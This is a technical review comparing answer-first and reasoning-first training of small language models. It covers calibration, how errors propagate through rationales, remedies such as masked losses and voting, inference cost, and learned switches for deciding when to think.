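In answer-first training examples, every explanation supports the answer before it. Training a student model on them may teach it to stop contradicting its own answers. Its output would then look more reliable, but readers would lose the contradictions that warn of a wrong answer. None of these studies measured this effect directly. A developer could do so by comparing how often explanations of wrong answers lead to a different answer before and after fine-tuning.

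Checking the explanation's claims is more informative. If a model answers $1,050 and then writes "149 × 7 = 1,050", a reader can catch the error with a calculator even though the answer and explanation agree. A reader or a search program can also look up factual claims, such as whether Psylocke is male. A false explanation doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, since the model may have reached a right answer in another way, but it is a good reason to recheck the answer.

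Agreement between the explanation and the answer is also weak evidence of how the model reached the answer. A model that reasons first can bypass its written steps too, but a tester can detect this by altering a step and checking whether the answer changes. This test is impossible when the answer comes first, because the model has written no steps yet. The explanation may still help a user understand the subject, but it is not a reliable record of the calculation.

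### Confidence and calibration

A developer can also judge an answer by the probability the model gives it. This is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. To measure calibration error, the developer sorts answers into groups of similar confidence and compares each group's confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = Σ<sub>b</sub> (n<sub>b</sub> / n) × |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>|

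Here n<sub>b</sub> is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 60% of them right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, all from overconfidence in the first group.

Zhu and colleagues found that training on rationales sometimes improved calibration, even beyond that of the model before fine-tuning. Calibration and accuracy tended to improve together, and both improvements depended on how difficult the task was. A developer who drops the reasoning on a hard maths task may therefore lose some calibration along with accuracy. The models were trained to reason first, so the finding doesn't show how explanations placed after the answer affect calibration.

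The order also changes what the model's confidence refers to. An answer-first model gives P(y | x), its confidence in the answer given the question alone. A reasoning-first model gives P(y | x, r), its confidence given one particular rationale. If that rationale contains "11 × 15 = 155" and ends in 139, the model may assign 139 a probability close to 1, because at that point it only has to copy the number. Its confidence then shows how clearly the rationale states an answer, not how likely the rationale is to be right. To recover its confidence given the question alone, the developer would have to average over the rationales it might have written:

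P(y | x) = Σ<sub>r</sub> P(r | x) P(y | x, r)

The answer-first model provides this kind of confidence from a single short output. It may be less accurate but better at indicating which of its answers need checking. A developer should measure its calibration error on a validation set before relying on that confidence.

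## Limiting error propagation while still reasoning first

A developer who keeps the reasoning before the answer can try to make wrong steps less common, which raises the share of clean rationales, or try to stop wrong steps from affecting the answer, which lowers the propagation rate. The table shows which of these each main remedy does.

| Remedy | What it acts on |
|---|---|
| Shorter or simpler training rationales | Making of errors |
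| Training on one part of a rationale at a time | Making of errors |
| Training only on the corrected part of a solution | Both |
| Training from the first wrong step | Making of errors |
| Training on inserted errors | Propagation |
| Voting over several rationales | Propagation into the final answer |
| Signals of doubt while the model writes | Propagation |

### Rationales that fit a small model

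Large reasoning models write long solutions in which they check their work and switch approaches. Training a student model on these solutions could teach it to recover from its mistakes, but it also gives the student more steps to get wrong.

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of each student model on solutions to 7,500 maths problems. One copy learned from long solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, and another from short solutions by Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives the average score on five maths benchmarks.

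| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 15.8 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 32.5 | 33.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 35.2 | 31.5 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters learned better from short solutions, and those with 7 billion or more learned better from long ones. Teacher size mattered in a similar way. The 0.5-billion-parameter student scored 20.4 with a 3-billion-parameter teacher and 16.9 with a 72-billion-parameter one, while the 7-billion-parameter student scored 42.3 with the smaller teacher and 48.9 with the larger. Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. The gap was narrower for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that specialised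 in maths, so it depends on what a student already knows as well as on its size.

Mixing one long solution with every four short ones raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student's score from 43.4, with short solutions alone, to 45.9. That gain is fragile because three extra right answers on a 40-question competition account for 1.5 of the 2.5 points.

More data can make up for some of the loss. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, trained models on between 8,000 and 220,000 long solutions by DeepSeek-R1. After 8,000 examples, Gemma-3-1B kept only about a quarter of the accuracy it had before fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-1.5B needed 32,000 examples to exceed its original accuracy. Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B never regained their original accuracy, and after all 220,000 examples they scored 11% and 15%, down from 14% and 24%.

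Luo and colleagues blame accumulated errors. The first 8,000 examples raised the share of Qwen responses that reflect on earlier steps from under 5% to about 75%, and in the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models those responses were about 2,000 tokens longer than the rest. The models learned to write "wait" before they learned to check anything. On arithmetic expressions with 5 to 15 operations, Qwen2.5-7B's responses grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens and its accuracy fell by 30%, although the problems needed no more operations than before.

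This shows that length and errors rose together, but training on a small amount of unfamiliar text could have caused both. Long rationales are not harmful in themselves, at least for larger models. Fine-tuning on 32,000 examples raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 50% to 66%, with responses of about 4,000 tokens. Short rationales are safer for a student model with 3 billion parameters or fewer and a few thousand training examples.

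### Learning a rationale in parts

The usual training loss averages over every token in a rationale, so a calculation such as "17 + 10 = 27" contributes little to the loss compared with the wording around it. *Skip-Thinking* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tries to correct this by splitting each rationale into two or four chunks and training the student on one chunk at a time, with the earlier chunks as context. Before each pass over the data, a search moves the chunk boundaries to the positions that make the text easiest for the student to predict. The same group proposed answer-first distillation, but this method keeps the reasoning first.

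They then removed each chunk in turn and let the student finish. If it still reached the right answer, they trained it to skip that chunk. The table gives results for GPT2-base, which has 124 million parameters.

| Task | Ordinary reasoning-first | Trained in chunks | Chunks with skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 14.44% | 17.77% | 22.77% |
| Joining the last letters of words | 21.33% | 25.33% | 28.00% |
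| Tracking swapped objects | 56.88% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| StrategyQA | 58.22% | 59.38% | 60.55% |

On each of three other arithmetic sets, the full method answered only three to five more questions correctly. Skipping made the student between 1.08 and 1.89 times as fast as the chunk-trained student that wrote everything. It saved the least time on the last-letter task, where nearly every chunk matters. A version that skipped all the intermediate reasoning scored only 11.33% on that task.

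A model with a sixth of GPT2-Large's parameters has now solved every test question in the swapped-objects task by reasoning first. In the group's 2024 experiments, GPT2-Large scored close to guessing on this task whether it reasoned or answered first. That failure must have come from the training or the rationales rather than the model's size, so a developer shouldn't give up on written reasoning because one training setup fails.

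Chen and colleagues found that chunk training raised the student's confidence in the tokens that carry the reasoning, from 89% to 93% on swapped objects. This suggests that the student makes fewer reasoning errors. A skipped chunk also can't contain a mistake. The study did not measure whether errors propagate to the answer.

### Training aimed at the error

Teachers' solutions sometimes contain a wrong step that the teacher later corrects. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the student to write both. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model Sees but Does Not Learn*, left the whole solution in the context but applied the loss only from the start of the final correction:

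L = −Σ<sub>t ≥ s</sub> log P(w<sub>t</sub> | w<sub>1</sub>, …, w<sub>t−1</sub>)

Here s is the first token of the final correction, or of the whole solution if there is no correction. If a teacher writes "11 × 15 = 155. Wait, 11 × 15 = 165," the student has 155 in its context and is trained to continue from that mistake, but not to write it. The method is therefore meant to reduce both errors and their propagation.

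With 20,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, the masked loss beat the ordinary one on all three maths benchmarks and for both models.

| Student | Loss | GSM8K | MATH | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 78.2 | 67.8 | 52.3 |
| | Corrections only | 83.1 | 71.3 | 58.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 74.1 | 57.9 | 45.2 |
| | Corrections only | 79.1 | 62.9 | 50.4 |

The paper's subtitle refers to eliminating error propagation, but these results are accuracy scores, which don't measure how many wrong steps still affected the answer. The mask also hides every correct step before the final correction, so the student trains on a shorter text. That alone might help, given how small models respond to long solutions. Jang and colleagues found somewhat better evidence of self-correction by adding "Wait!" to the models' output at test time. This changed accuracy by −0.9 to +0.6 points after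 ordinary training and +1.1 to +2.3 points after masked training.

A more demanding method is to find the student's own first mistake. *CausalOPD* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to diagnose faults in ventilation equipment, diagnose respiratory illness and judge insider-trading cases. The student writes its reasoning as steps from evidence to mechanism to conclusion. A much larger teacher, given the correct conclusion and a set of domain rules, marks each step as verified, violated or unresolved. Training then keeps the verified steps before the first violation and uses reinforcement learning on what comes after them. It starts with mistakes about evidence and moves on to later stages once those become rare. The student writes new attempts in every round.

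The table gives averages over the three domains. The last column is the ratio of wrong conclusions to rationales that failed the check, assuming that a fully valid rationale always ends in the right conclusion.

| Training | Every step valid | Right conclusion | Implied propagation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's rationales | 52.6% | 68.2% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning on whole responses | 64.4% | 77.1% | 64% |
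| Reinforcement learning from the first wrong step | 83.2% | 88.6% | 68% |

The method raised the share of valid rationales by 31 percentage points over imitation, but about two thirds of the faulty ones still ended in a wrong conclusion. This is expected, because the retained text stops before the wrong step, so the student learns to write a better step there rather than recover from a bad one. On the ventilation task, the share of rationales with a detected violation fell from 35% to 2% over five rounds.

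Training from a randomly chosen step gave only 41% of the benefit of training from the located error. After training from the located error, 4.4% of correct conclusions followed reasoning with a confirmed violation, compared with 19.1% after imitation. Human raters agreed with 91% to 92% of the automatic judgements of whole rationales.

The method requires a curated set of rules for each domain and a teacher that checks every attempt, which limits it to fields where someone can write such rules down. Zhang and colleagues also did not train a model to answer directly. Diagnosis from a fixed list of illnesses resembles the tasks on which answer-first students do best, so a student trained to answer first might come close to the 81.6% accuracy on respiratory illness, though without the checked reasoning.

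### Why practice on inserted errors fails

Inserting errors with a program and training the student to correct them would take far fewer resources. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. In a fifth of the training examples, they inserted a wrong step and the words "Ah! I made a mistake" before each of up to four correct steps. As in the masked training above, they did not train the student to write the wrong steps.

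Accuracy on multiplication rose by less than 5 points compared with training on clean solutions. On Sudoku it rose by about 10 points for the Qwen and Llama models and not at all for Gemma.

The students had learned to correct errors, but mostly only inserted ones. Wu and colleagues tested this by cutting solutions off just after the first error and letting the students continue. Some solutions contained inserted errors, while others contained the natural errors of a counterpart to each student that had trained only on clean solutions.

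| Student and task | Measure | Inserted errors | Model-made errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | Recognised | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | Recognised | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication | Recognised | 100% | 78% |
| | Corrected | 99% | 40% |

For at least 95% of the model-made multiplication errors checked, the insertion program produced exactly the same wrong step within 10,000 tries, so the inserted errors did not simply look different from the model-made ones.

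The difference seems to lie in where the errors occur. A program inserts an error at a random step, usually one the model would have got right, so the model's own calculation contradicts it. When the model makes an error itself, recalculating that step tends to give the same wrong number. Qwen repeated the original error in a quarter of the multiplication cases it failed to correct.

Difficulty in checking can't be the whole explanation, because recognition fell most steeply on Sudoku, where it is easy to see whether a move breaks a rule. The finding also shows how much tests that alter a step can overstate a model's ability to correct errors, since a model that corrects 99% of inserted errors may correct only 40% of natural ones.

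These results are compatible with the gains from masking because the baselines differed. Jang and colleagues compared their students with ones trained to write the teacher's mistakes, whereas the comparison students here had seen only clean solutions. Together, the two studies suggest that removing wrong steps from the loss helps a student, while adding artificial ones for practice does little. Students might learn more from many natural corrections. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on 800,000 solutions by a reasoning model, had low propagation rates in Jia and Mu's test, although the errors in that test were also inserted.

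### Voting over several rationales

Without changing the model, a developer can also sample several rationales for each question and return the most common answer, a method known as self-consistency. It works when different rationales make different errors. If two of five rationales for the carpet problem end in the correct answer, 149, and the others end in 139, 159 and 1,049, then 149 wins with two votes.

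The smallest models often make too many errors for voting to work well. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, compared one greedy rationale with a vote over five samples, using Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B at ordinary precision and compressed to 4 bits per parameter. Across eight combinations of model and maths benchmark, with 200 problems each, the effect of voting ranged from a 3-percentage-point loss in accuracy to a 7-point gain. Voting changed 4% to 12.5% of all answers from wrong to right and 3% to 10.5% from right to wrong, and it used five times as much compute.

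With 200 problems, chance typically produces a difference of 2 to 3 points. Only the uncompressed Gemma model's gains, of 5.5 and 7 points, are more than twice that, and the 3-point loss may be due to chance. The gains were small because the samples often disagreed. Five samples from the uncompressed Qwen model contained 3.8 different answers on average, and on 72% of problems the winning answer had at most two votes.

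Yang and colleagues cut the computation needed for voting by 36% to 79%. They had the model write one greedy rationale first, used features such as its token probabilities to judge whether a vote might help, and sampled more rationales only when it might. The method kept about 98% of the accuracy from voting, though the lower bound of the uncertainty around that figure is between 76% and 86%.

Voting over more samples doesn't help when the model's most common answer is wrong. If a single sample gives the right option 30% of the time and one particular wrong option 45% of the time, a vote over 64 samples is right less than 10% of the time.

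*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested majority voting on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting over 64 samples raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% and 66% of the questions, respectively. The averages rose because large gains on a few questions outweighed losses on many. Even on the questions where Llama's samples agreed most, the majority answer was right only 28.6% of the time.

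One refinement of voting gives more weight to stable answers. Iwase and colleagues do this with a method called prefix consistency. As in the test described earlier, the model rewrites the last quarter of each rationale, and the method checks whether the same answer reappears. In one version, an answer that reappears gets a full vote, and an answer that appears only once gets an eighth of a vote. This helps because right answers reappear more often than wrong ones. For the 9-billion-parameter Nemotron model, right answers reappeared in 45% to 81% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and wrong answers in 38% to 55%.

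With only two possible answers and many samples, plain voting succeeds if the model is right more than half the time. Prefix consistency needs only

share of right answers > r<sub>W</sub> / (r<sub>C</sub> + r<sub>W</sub>)

where r<sub>C</sub> and r<sub>W</sub> are the rates at which right and wrong answers reappear. On one set of competition problems, Nemotron's rates were 79.3% and 49.6%, which lowers the threshold from 50% to 38%.

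Across five models and four benchmarks, prefix consistency needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than plain voting, and up to 21 times fewer, to get nearly all of the accuracy that voting can add. The savings were largest where plain voting used a very large number of tokens. With a 120-billion-parameter model on science problems, plain voting used 2.5 million tokens to get 99% of the possible gain, and prefix consistency used about 5% of that. To get 75% of the gain, plain voting needed only 45,000 tokens, and prefix consistency used about a third fewer.

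Prefix consistency worked least well for Nemotron, the only model below 14 billion parameters. On three of the four benchmarks, asking the model whether each answer was true separated its right and wrong answers better than prefix consistency did. A developer with a small student model should therefore test both signals before generating extra endings. Another way to save tokens is to finish only the samples that start well, as Liao and colleagues did.

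### Signals of doubt while the model writes

Voting requires the model to generate several rationales. It would take less compute to interrupt a single rationale when it goes wrong and prompt the model to reconsider. This works only if someone or something notices the error and the model can then repair it.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested both requirements on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and on the 14.7-billion-parameter Phi-4. The models solved maths problems and stated their confidence after every step. A large model, Claude Opus 5.5, located the first wrong step in each solution. At that step, the four models' average confidence ranged from 95% to 99.9%, so a small model's stated confidence is useless for detecting its errors.

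To test repair, Theron cut solutions off after the first wrong step, then either set the stated confidence to 95%, set it to 10%, or added text beginning "Wait, I think" that identified the step as containing an error. The model had solved each problem in some attempts but not in others. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer.

| Model | Unchanged | 95% confidence | 10% confidence | Told which step is wrong |
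|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4% | 21.2% | 27.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4% | 10.6% | 20.8% | 35.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.6% | 4.7% | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| Phi-4 | 3.0% | 2.0% | 24.5% | 43.0% |

Doubt helped every model recover more often, but none recovered even half the time, although the exact step was identified in the text. The figures for Phi-4 are very uncertain because they come from only 25 cut-off solutions. Instructing Llama to re-examine earlier steps whenever confidence fell below 50% raised its recovery rate at 10% confidence from 20.8% to 32.5%. In that condition, 92% of its continuations contained words such as "wait" or "mistake", so most of its attempts at repair failed.

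The first column also measures propagation. When Llama continued normally from its own first error, about 87% of the answers were wrong. The same model's rate was 12.4% in Jia and Mu's GSM8K test, which used inserted errors. The problems here were harder for the model, which explains part of the gap, but Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the source of the errors also matters.

Doubt does harm when the step was right. After correct steps, lowering the stated confidence from 95% to 10% cut Llama's accuracy from 81.8% to 68.8%, and from 76.2% to 53.4% with the instruction to re-examine. An outside monitor therefore has to be right often enough to pay for its false alarms. If doubt raises accuracy by g after a wrong step and lowers it by h after a right one, the share of alarms that must be correct is

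break-even share = h / (g + h)

For Llama without the instruction, g is 10.2 points and h is 13.0, so at least 56% of the alarms must point to real errors. That threshold is probably somewhat too low, because Theron measured g against a stated confidence of 95%, which made Llama less likely to recover than leaving the text unchanged. With the instruction, the threshold is 28% for Qwen, 59% for Llama and 81% for Mistral.

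A monitor that checks every step also has many chances to interrupt correct work. If it wrongly flags 5% of correct steps and the first real error comes at step six, the chance of reaching that step without a false alarm is 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 77%.

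## Cost, and choosing the order for a task or a question

Reasoning first and answering first rarely cost the same to run, even when they are equally accurate. A developer has to weigh the time and money a written rationale takes against the errors it prevents, either once for the whole task or for each question.

### Why a rationale takes time

A model reads a question all at once but writes its output one token at a time, so the time it takes is roughly

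time per question ≈ reading time + output tokens × time per token

Cost follows the same pattern, because providers usually charge by the token and developers who use their own hardware pay for the time it is busy. Running many questions at once lowers the cost of each but doesn't shorten the wait for any of them.

Chen and colleagues timed GPT2-Large (774 million parameters) in both orders, stopping the answer-first student as soon as it had answered. The table gives average seconds per question.

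| Dataset | Reasoning-first | Answer-first | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 11.88 | 0.09 | 132 |
| Date Understanding | 6.44 | 0.10 | 64 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 7.13 | 0.12 | 59 |

These ratios mostly reflect how many tokens each student writes. If a yes-or-no answer takes one or two tokens, a student working at the same pace would write about 130 to 260 tokens in 11.88 seconds, which fits the 300-token limit that Chen and colleagues set for rationales. A modern server would be much faster in both orders. The ratio would be smaller for a student that needs only two lines of arithmetic.

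An answer-only student saves just as much time, since it also writes nothing before the answer. The choice between answer-first and answer-only training therefore depends on whether the explanations improve accuracy.

The saving disappears if every user wants the explanation, because both students then write the same number of tokens. The answer-first student still shows its answer sooner, and it can leave out the explanation unless a user asks for it. If users asked for one on 5% of StrategyQA questions, the average time would be about 0.7 seconds (0.09 + 0.05 × 11.79).

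### Coding tumour diagnoses

The difference in time can be just as large with newer models. In *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding*, Lenz, Ortiz Rosario and colleagues (2025) tested models on 2,024 short German descriptions of tumours. The models had to give each tumour its code in ICD-10, a standard classification of diseases. For example, the code for a carcinoma in the middle lobe of the lung is C34.2. Three of the models, Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, can either think before answering or answer directly.

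When Lenz and colleagues tested models on assigning codes to descriptions, direct answers took 0.05 to 0.19 seconds per question on average, and answers after thinking took 7.9 to 37 seconds. Thinking did not raise the share of exactly correct codes, and often lowered it, though it slightly raised the share with the first three characters right. Thinking was tested on only a tenth of the descriptions, so small differences in accuracy may be due to chance. The task also suits direct answers because it mostly tests recall.

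Fine-tuning on direct answers helped far more. After training on about 518,000 short questions and answers from public catalogues, Qwen3-8B gave the exact code in 42.5% of its valid answers, up from 6.7%. Missing details in the descriptions limit any model to about 70%. The training took 110 hours on one GPU. Thinking took 7.9 seconds per question, so answering directly would save enough computing time to offset the training after about 50,000 questions.

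The fine-tuned models no longer used the thinking mode even when it was switched on, so the study doesn't show how well they would have done after training on rationales.

### Weighing accuracy against cost

A developer can choose an order for a whole task in four steps.

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model in each order and run both on held-out questions, recording the accuracy a and the average cost c per question.
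2. Calculate the cost per correct answer for each copy.
3. If the cheaper copy is at least as accurate, choose it.
4. Otherwise, calculate the price of each extra correct answer and compare it with the cost of an error.

With R for reasoning-first and A for answer-first, the two quantities are

cost per correct answer = c / a

price of each extra correct answer = (c<sub>R</sub> − c<sub>A</sub>) / (a<sub>R</sub> − a<sub>A</sub>)

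*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) proposes the first quantity as a general measure of a model's efficiency. It is the right measure if a program can recognise wrong answers, as software tests can for code, and the model can try again until it succeeds. If wrong answers go unnoticed, the second quantity is the better guide, because a very cheap model may have the lowest cost per correct answer while getting most questions wrong.

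On StrategyQA, GPT2-Large got 63.90% of questions right when it answered first and 63.61% when it reasoned first. A correct answer took on average 0.09 / 0.639 = 0.14 seconds of computing time when it answered first and 11.88 / 0.636 = 18.7 seconds when it reasoned first. Answering first was faster and no less accurate, so it is the choice at step 3.

Even if reasoning first proved 3 percentage points more accurate in a larger test, each extra correct answer would take 11.79 / 0.03, or 393 seconds, of computing time. Reasoning first would be worthwhile only if a developer valued an extra correct answer more than those six and a half minutes.

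Reasoning first can easily be the better choice when errors are expensive. Suppose a carpet shop uses a small model to calculate quotes like Jesse's, and each wrong quote costs the shop $2 in staff time. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Answer-first | Reasoning-first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Computing cost per quote | 0.02 cents | 1 cent |
| Cost per correct quote | 0.03 cents | 1.1 cents |
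| Computing cost plus cost of errors, per quote | 80 cents | 21 cents |

With reasoning first, each extra correct quote costs 0.98 / 0.30, or 3.3 cents, and prevents a $2 loss. This saves the shop money even though the average cost per correct quote is over 30 times as high as with answering first. Answering first is cheaper overall only if a wrong quote costs the shop less than 3.3 cents.

The choice of order can change when some errors do more harm than others. If a missed illness is worse than a false alarm, for example, the developer should weigh the two separately. Reasoning first may also be unacceptable, however little it costs, if a user will not wait 12 seconds.

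### What longer thinking buys in small models

Recent hybrid models, which can think or answer directly, provide real figures for the same calculation. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3.5 on six benchmarks of questions about images, many of them mathematical, in *You Only Think Once*. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

| Parameters | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, thinking | Tokens, direct | Tokens, thinking | Tokens per extra correct answer |
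|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 38.3% | 37.3% | 7,000 | 17,300 | No gain |
| 2 billion | 59.9% | 60.0% | 3,200 | 13,600 | About 10 million |
| 4 billion | 68.7% | 75.2% | 2,000 | 9,100 | About 109,000 |

Thinking is probably worth paying for with the 4-billion-parameter model. At an illustrative price of 10 cents per million tokens, an extra correct answer would cost about one cent. The two smaller models used far more tokens when thinking, for practically no gain.

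Tan and colleagues found that thinking failed mainly because the model got stuck repeating itself or ran out of tokens before answering. When it finished its reasoning, it was usually right. Much of the harm from thinking in a very small model therefore comes from unfinished reasoning rather than from errors that carry through to the final answer.

In this study's direct mode, the model writes a short solution before its answer, so it isn't answering first. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found more generally that direct mode in released hybrid models behaves like a milder form of thinking. The table therefore compares long reasoning with short reasoning, and the extra compute that reasoning needs over a truly direct answer could be quite different.

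### A rule of thumb for small models

A developer who can't run both orders might follow the October 2025 survey by Chen and colleagues, which recommends answer-first training for small models. For complex tasks, the survey recommends reasoning first, because a model that answers first loses the ability to break a problem into parts.

One of the survey's reasons for answering first is that small models have to respond quickly, which is sound as long as nobody needs the explanation. Another is that small models often make mistakes in their reasoning, but this leaves out how they perform without it. A small model that often makes mistakes in written arithmetic is usually even worse at arithmetic it can't write down. When Zhu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths, reasoning first beat answer-only training by more than 40 points.

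Whether a question breaks down into easier steps is a more useful guide to when to answer first than whether the task is simple. The dementia results showed that simplicity is not a good guide.

Answer-first training has now been tested on models larger than those listed in the survey, which were all below 3 billion parameters. Su and colleagues used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Shi and colleagues used models with up to 32 billion. In both studies, answer-first training still beat reasoning-first training at the larger sizes, so its advantage does not depend on the model being small.

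### Choosing an order for each question

Many tasks mix questions that a model can answer directly with questions that need step-by-step reasoning. A switch that picks the order for each question could therefore beat both fixed orders. If each order is right on 64% of questions, including 10% that only that order gets right, a perfect switch would score 74%.

A real switch will gain less, because it has to choose before the right answer is known. On yes-or-no questions, some of those differences also come from lucky guesses, which no switch can predict.

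In *Think or Not?*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) study a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model that operates a phone by choosing the next action. They report that 52.1% of its answers stayed right without thinking and another 14.5% were right only without thinking. These shares imply an accuracy of at least 66.6% without thinking, but the paper's appendix gives 39% without thinking and 67% with it, for what appears to be the same comparison. Until someone explains the conflict, the two shares are weak evidence of how much a switch could gain.

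### The adaptive method of Chen and colleagues

Chen and colleagues first determine which order suits each training question, then train one student to switch between the two orders itself.

1. They fine-tune two trial models on the same questions, one in each order.
2. For each question, they measure how well each trial model predicts the correct answer and the teacher's rationale in its own order. The question gets the order with the lower loss. With five-fold cross-validation, the trial models train on four fifths of the questions and score the remaining fifth, in rotation, so they never score a question they trained on.
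3. They add a perception module to the student, which reads the question and produces a soft prompt. This is a set of vectors that the model treats like extra words in its input, although they correspond to no real words.
4. They train the module and the student together, with each question's target in its assigned order. At test time, the soft prompt steers the student towards one order or the other.

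The adaptive student matched or beat the better of the two fixed orders in all 24 combinations of student and dataset. The average gain over answer-first training was 1.3 points for GPT2-Large and 1.6 points for T5-Large. Chen and colleagues also combined the method with three other methods of distilling rationales. Across four tasks and two students, the adaptive version beat the answer-first version of the same method in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other.

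To see which parts mattered, they removed the soft prompt, the loss comparison or both. Without the loss comparison, they assigned a question to answer-first order if the answer-first trial model got it right, and to reasoning-first order otherwise. The table gives GPT2-Large's accuracy.

| Training | StrategyQA | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 62.88% | 20.55% |
| Soft prompt only | 63.31% | 21.11% |
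| Loss comparison only | 63.90% | 21.11% |
| Both parts | 65.06% | 25.55% |
| Answer-first for every question | 63.90% | 23.88% |

The method beat plain answer-first training on these tasks only when it used both parts. The margins were only eight questions out of 687 on StrategyQA and three out of 180 on MultiArith. Any single result could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain gains in almost every comparison.

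Comparing losses is a strange way to choose an order, because a lower loss doesn't directly show that an order is more likely to give the right answer. Two perfect models would have the same total loss on every question, whether the answer or the rationale came first, so any difference between the trial models comes from imperfect learning. Since rationales are long, most of that difference probably concerns their wording.

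The assignments look reasonable but not reliable. The student answered "Is Christmas celebrated during winter?" directly, but reasoned first about whether a football viewer could watch wrestling during the commercial breaks and whether ontology requires a scalpel. Chen and colleagues thought five of 20 sampled questions seemed to belong in the other group. They attribute this to the student's own abilities, since a question that is easy for a person may be hard for a small model.

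The method also takes a lot of computation to train. Besides the final student, it trains two trial models for each of five folds, for a total of ten extra runs, each on 80% of the data. If each trial model makes as many passes over its data as the final student, the whole procedure takes about nine times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning.

The adaptive student is also slower than a student that always answers first. Chen and colleagues timed the two fixed orders but not the adaptive student. If it reasoned first on half of the StrategyQA questions, it would average about 6 seconds per question, and each correct answer gained over answer-first training would take about 500 seconds.

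### Switches learned by reinforcement

In newer methods, the model learns through reinforcement learning when it can skip its reasoning. Wang and colleagues start with "thought dropout", fine-tuning the model on examples where a random half of the rationales are blank. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers, with or without a rationale. The first step proved necessary because the model almost never skipped its reasoning when they merely told it to do so on simple questions.

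On the phone task, the selective 3-billion-parameter model chose the right type of action 75% of the time, compared with 74% for a model trained to think every time, and it used about 900 tokens per task instead of 3,700. On geometry problems, accuracy rose from 37% to 51% and output fell from 272 to 96 tokens. The phone result is the fairer comparison because both models were fine-tuned before reinforcement learning. On geometry, only the selective model was fine-tuned first, which may account for much of its gain.

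Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a switch called AutoThink into reasoning models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Their basic reward gives 2 points for a right answer without thinking, 1 for a right answer with thinking, 0 for a wrong answer with thinking and −1 for a wrong answer without it. Let p be the chance of a right answer without thinking and q the chance with it. Skipping then earns more on average when

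2p − (1 − p) > q, or p > (1 + q) / 3

Under this reward, a model that is right 80% of the time with thinking should skip thinking whenever its chance of being right without it is above 60%. Accuracy on such questions can therefore fall by up to 20 percentage points in exchange for shorter output. Developers should choose different rewards if errors would have serious consequences.

With this reward alone, the model soon thought about every question. When Tu and colleagues added a bonus for short answers, it stopped thinking altogether. They prevented both outcomes by training in three stages. The first lowers the reward for whichever mode the model uses more than half the time, the second uses the basic reward, and the third also favours short correct answers.

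The table gives averages over five maths benchmarks for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Model and instruction | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original, always thinking | 48.6% | 10,633 |
| Original, told not to think | 37.5% | 2,528 |
| AutoThink, choosing for itself | 51.7% | 5,108 |
| AutoThink, told not to think | 50.9% | 4,722 |

AutoThink was more accurate than the original model and used about half the tokens. But choosing when to think contributed little, because the trained model did nearly as well when told never to think (last row). Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may then move its reasoning to the part of the output meant for the answer. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from learning to reason more briefly.

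For the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy stayed about the same (64.8% against 64.4%) and the number of tokens fell by 41%.

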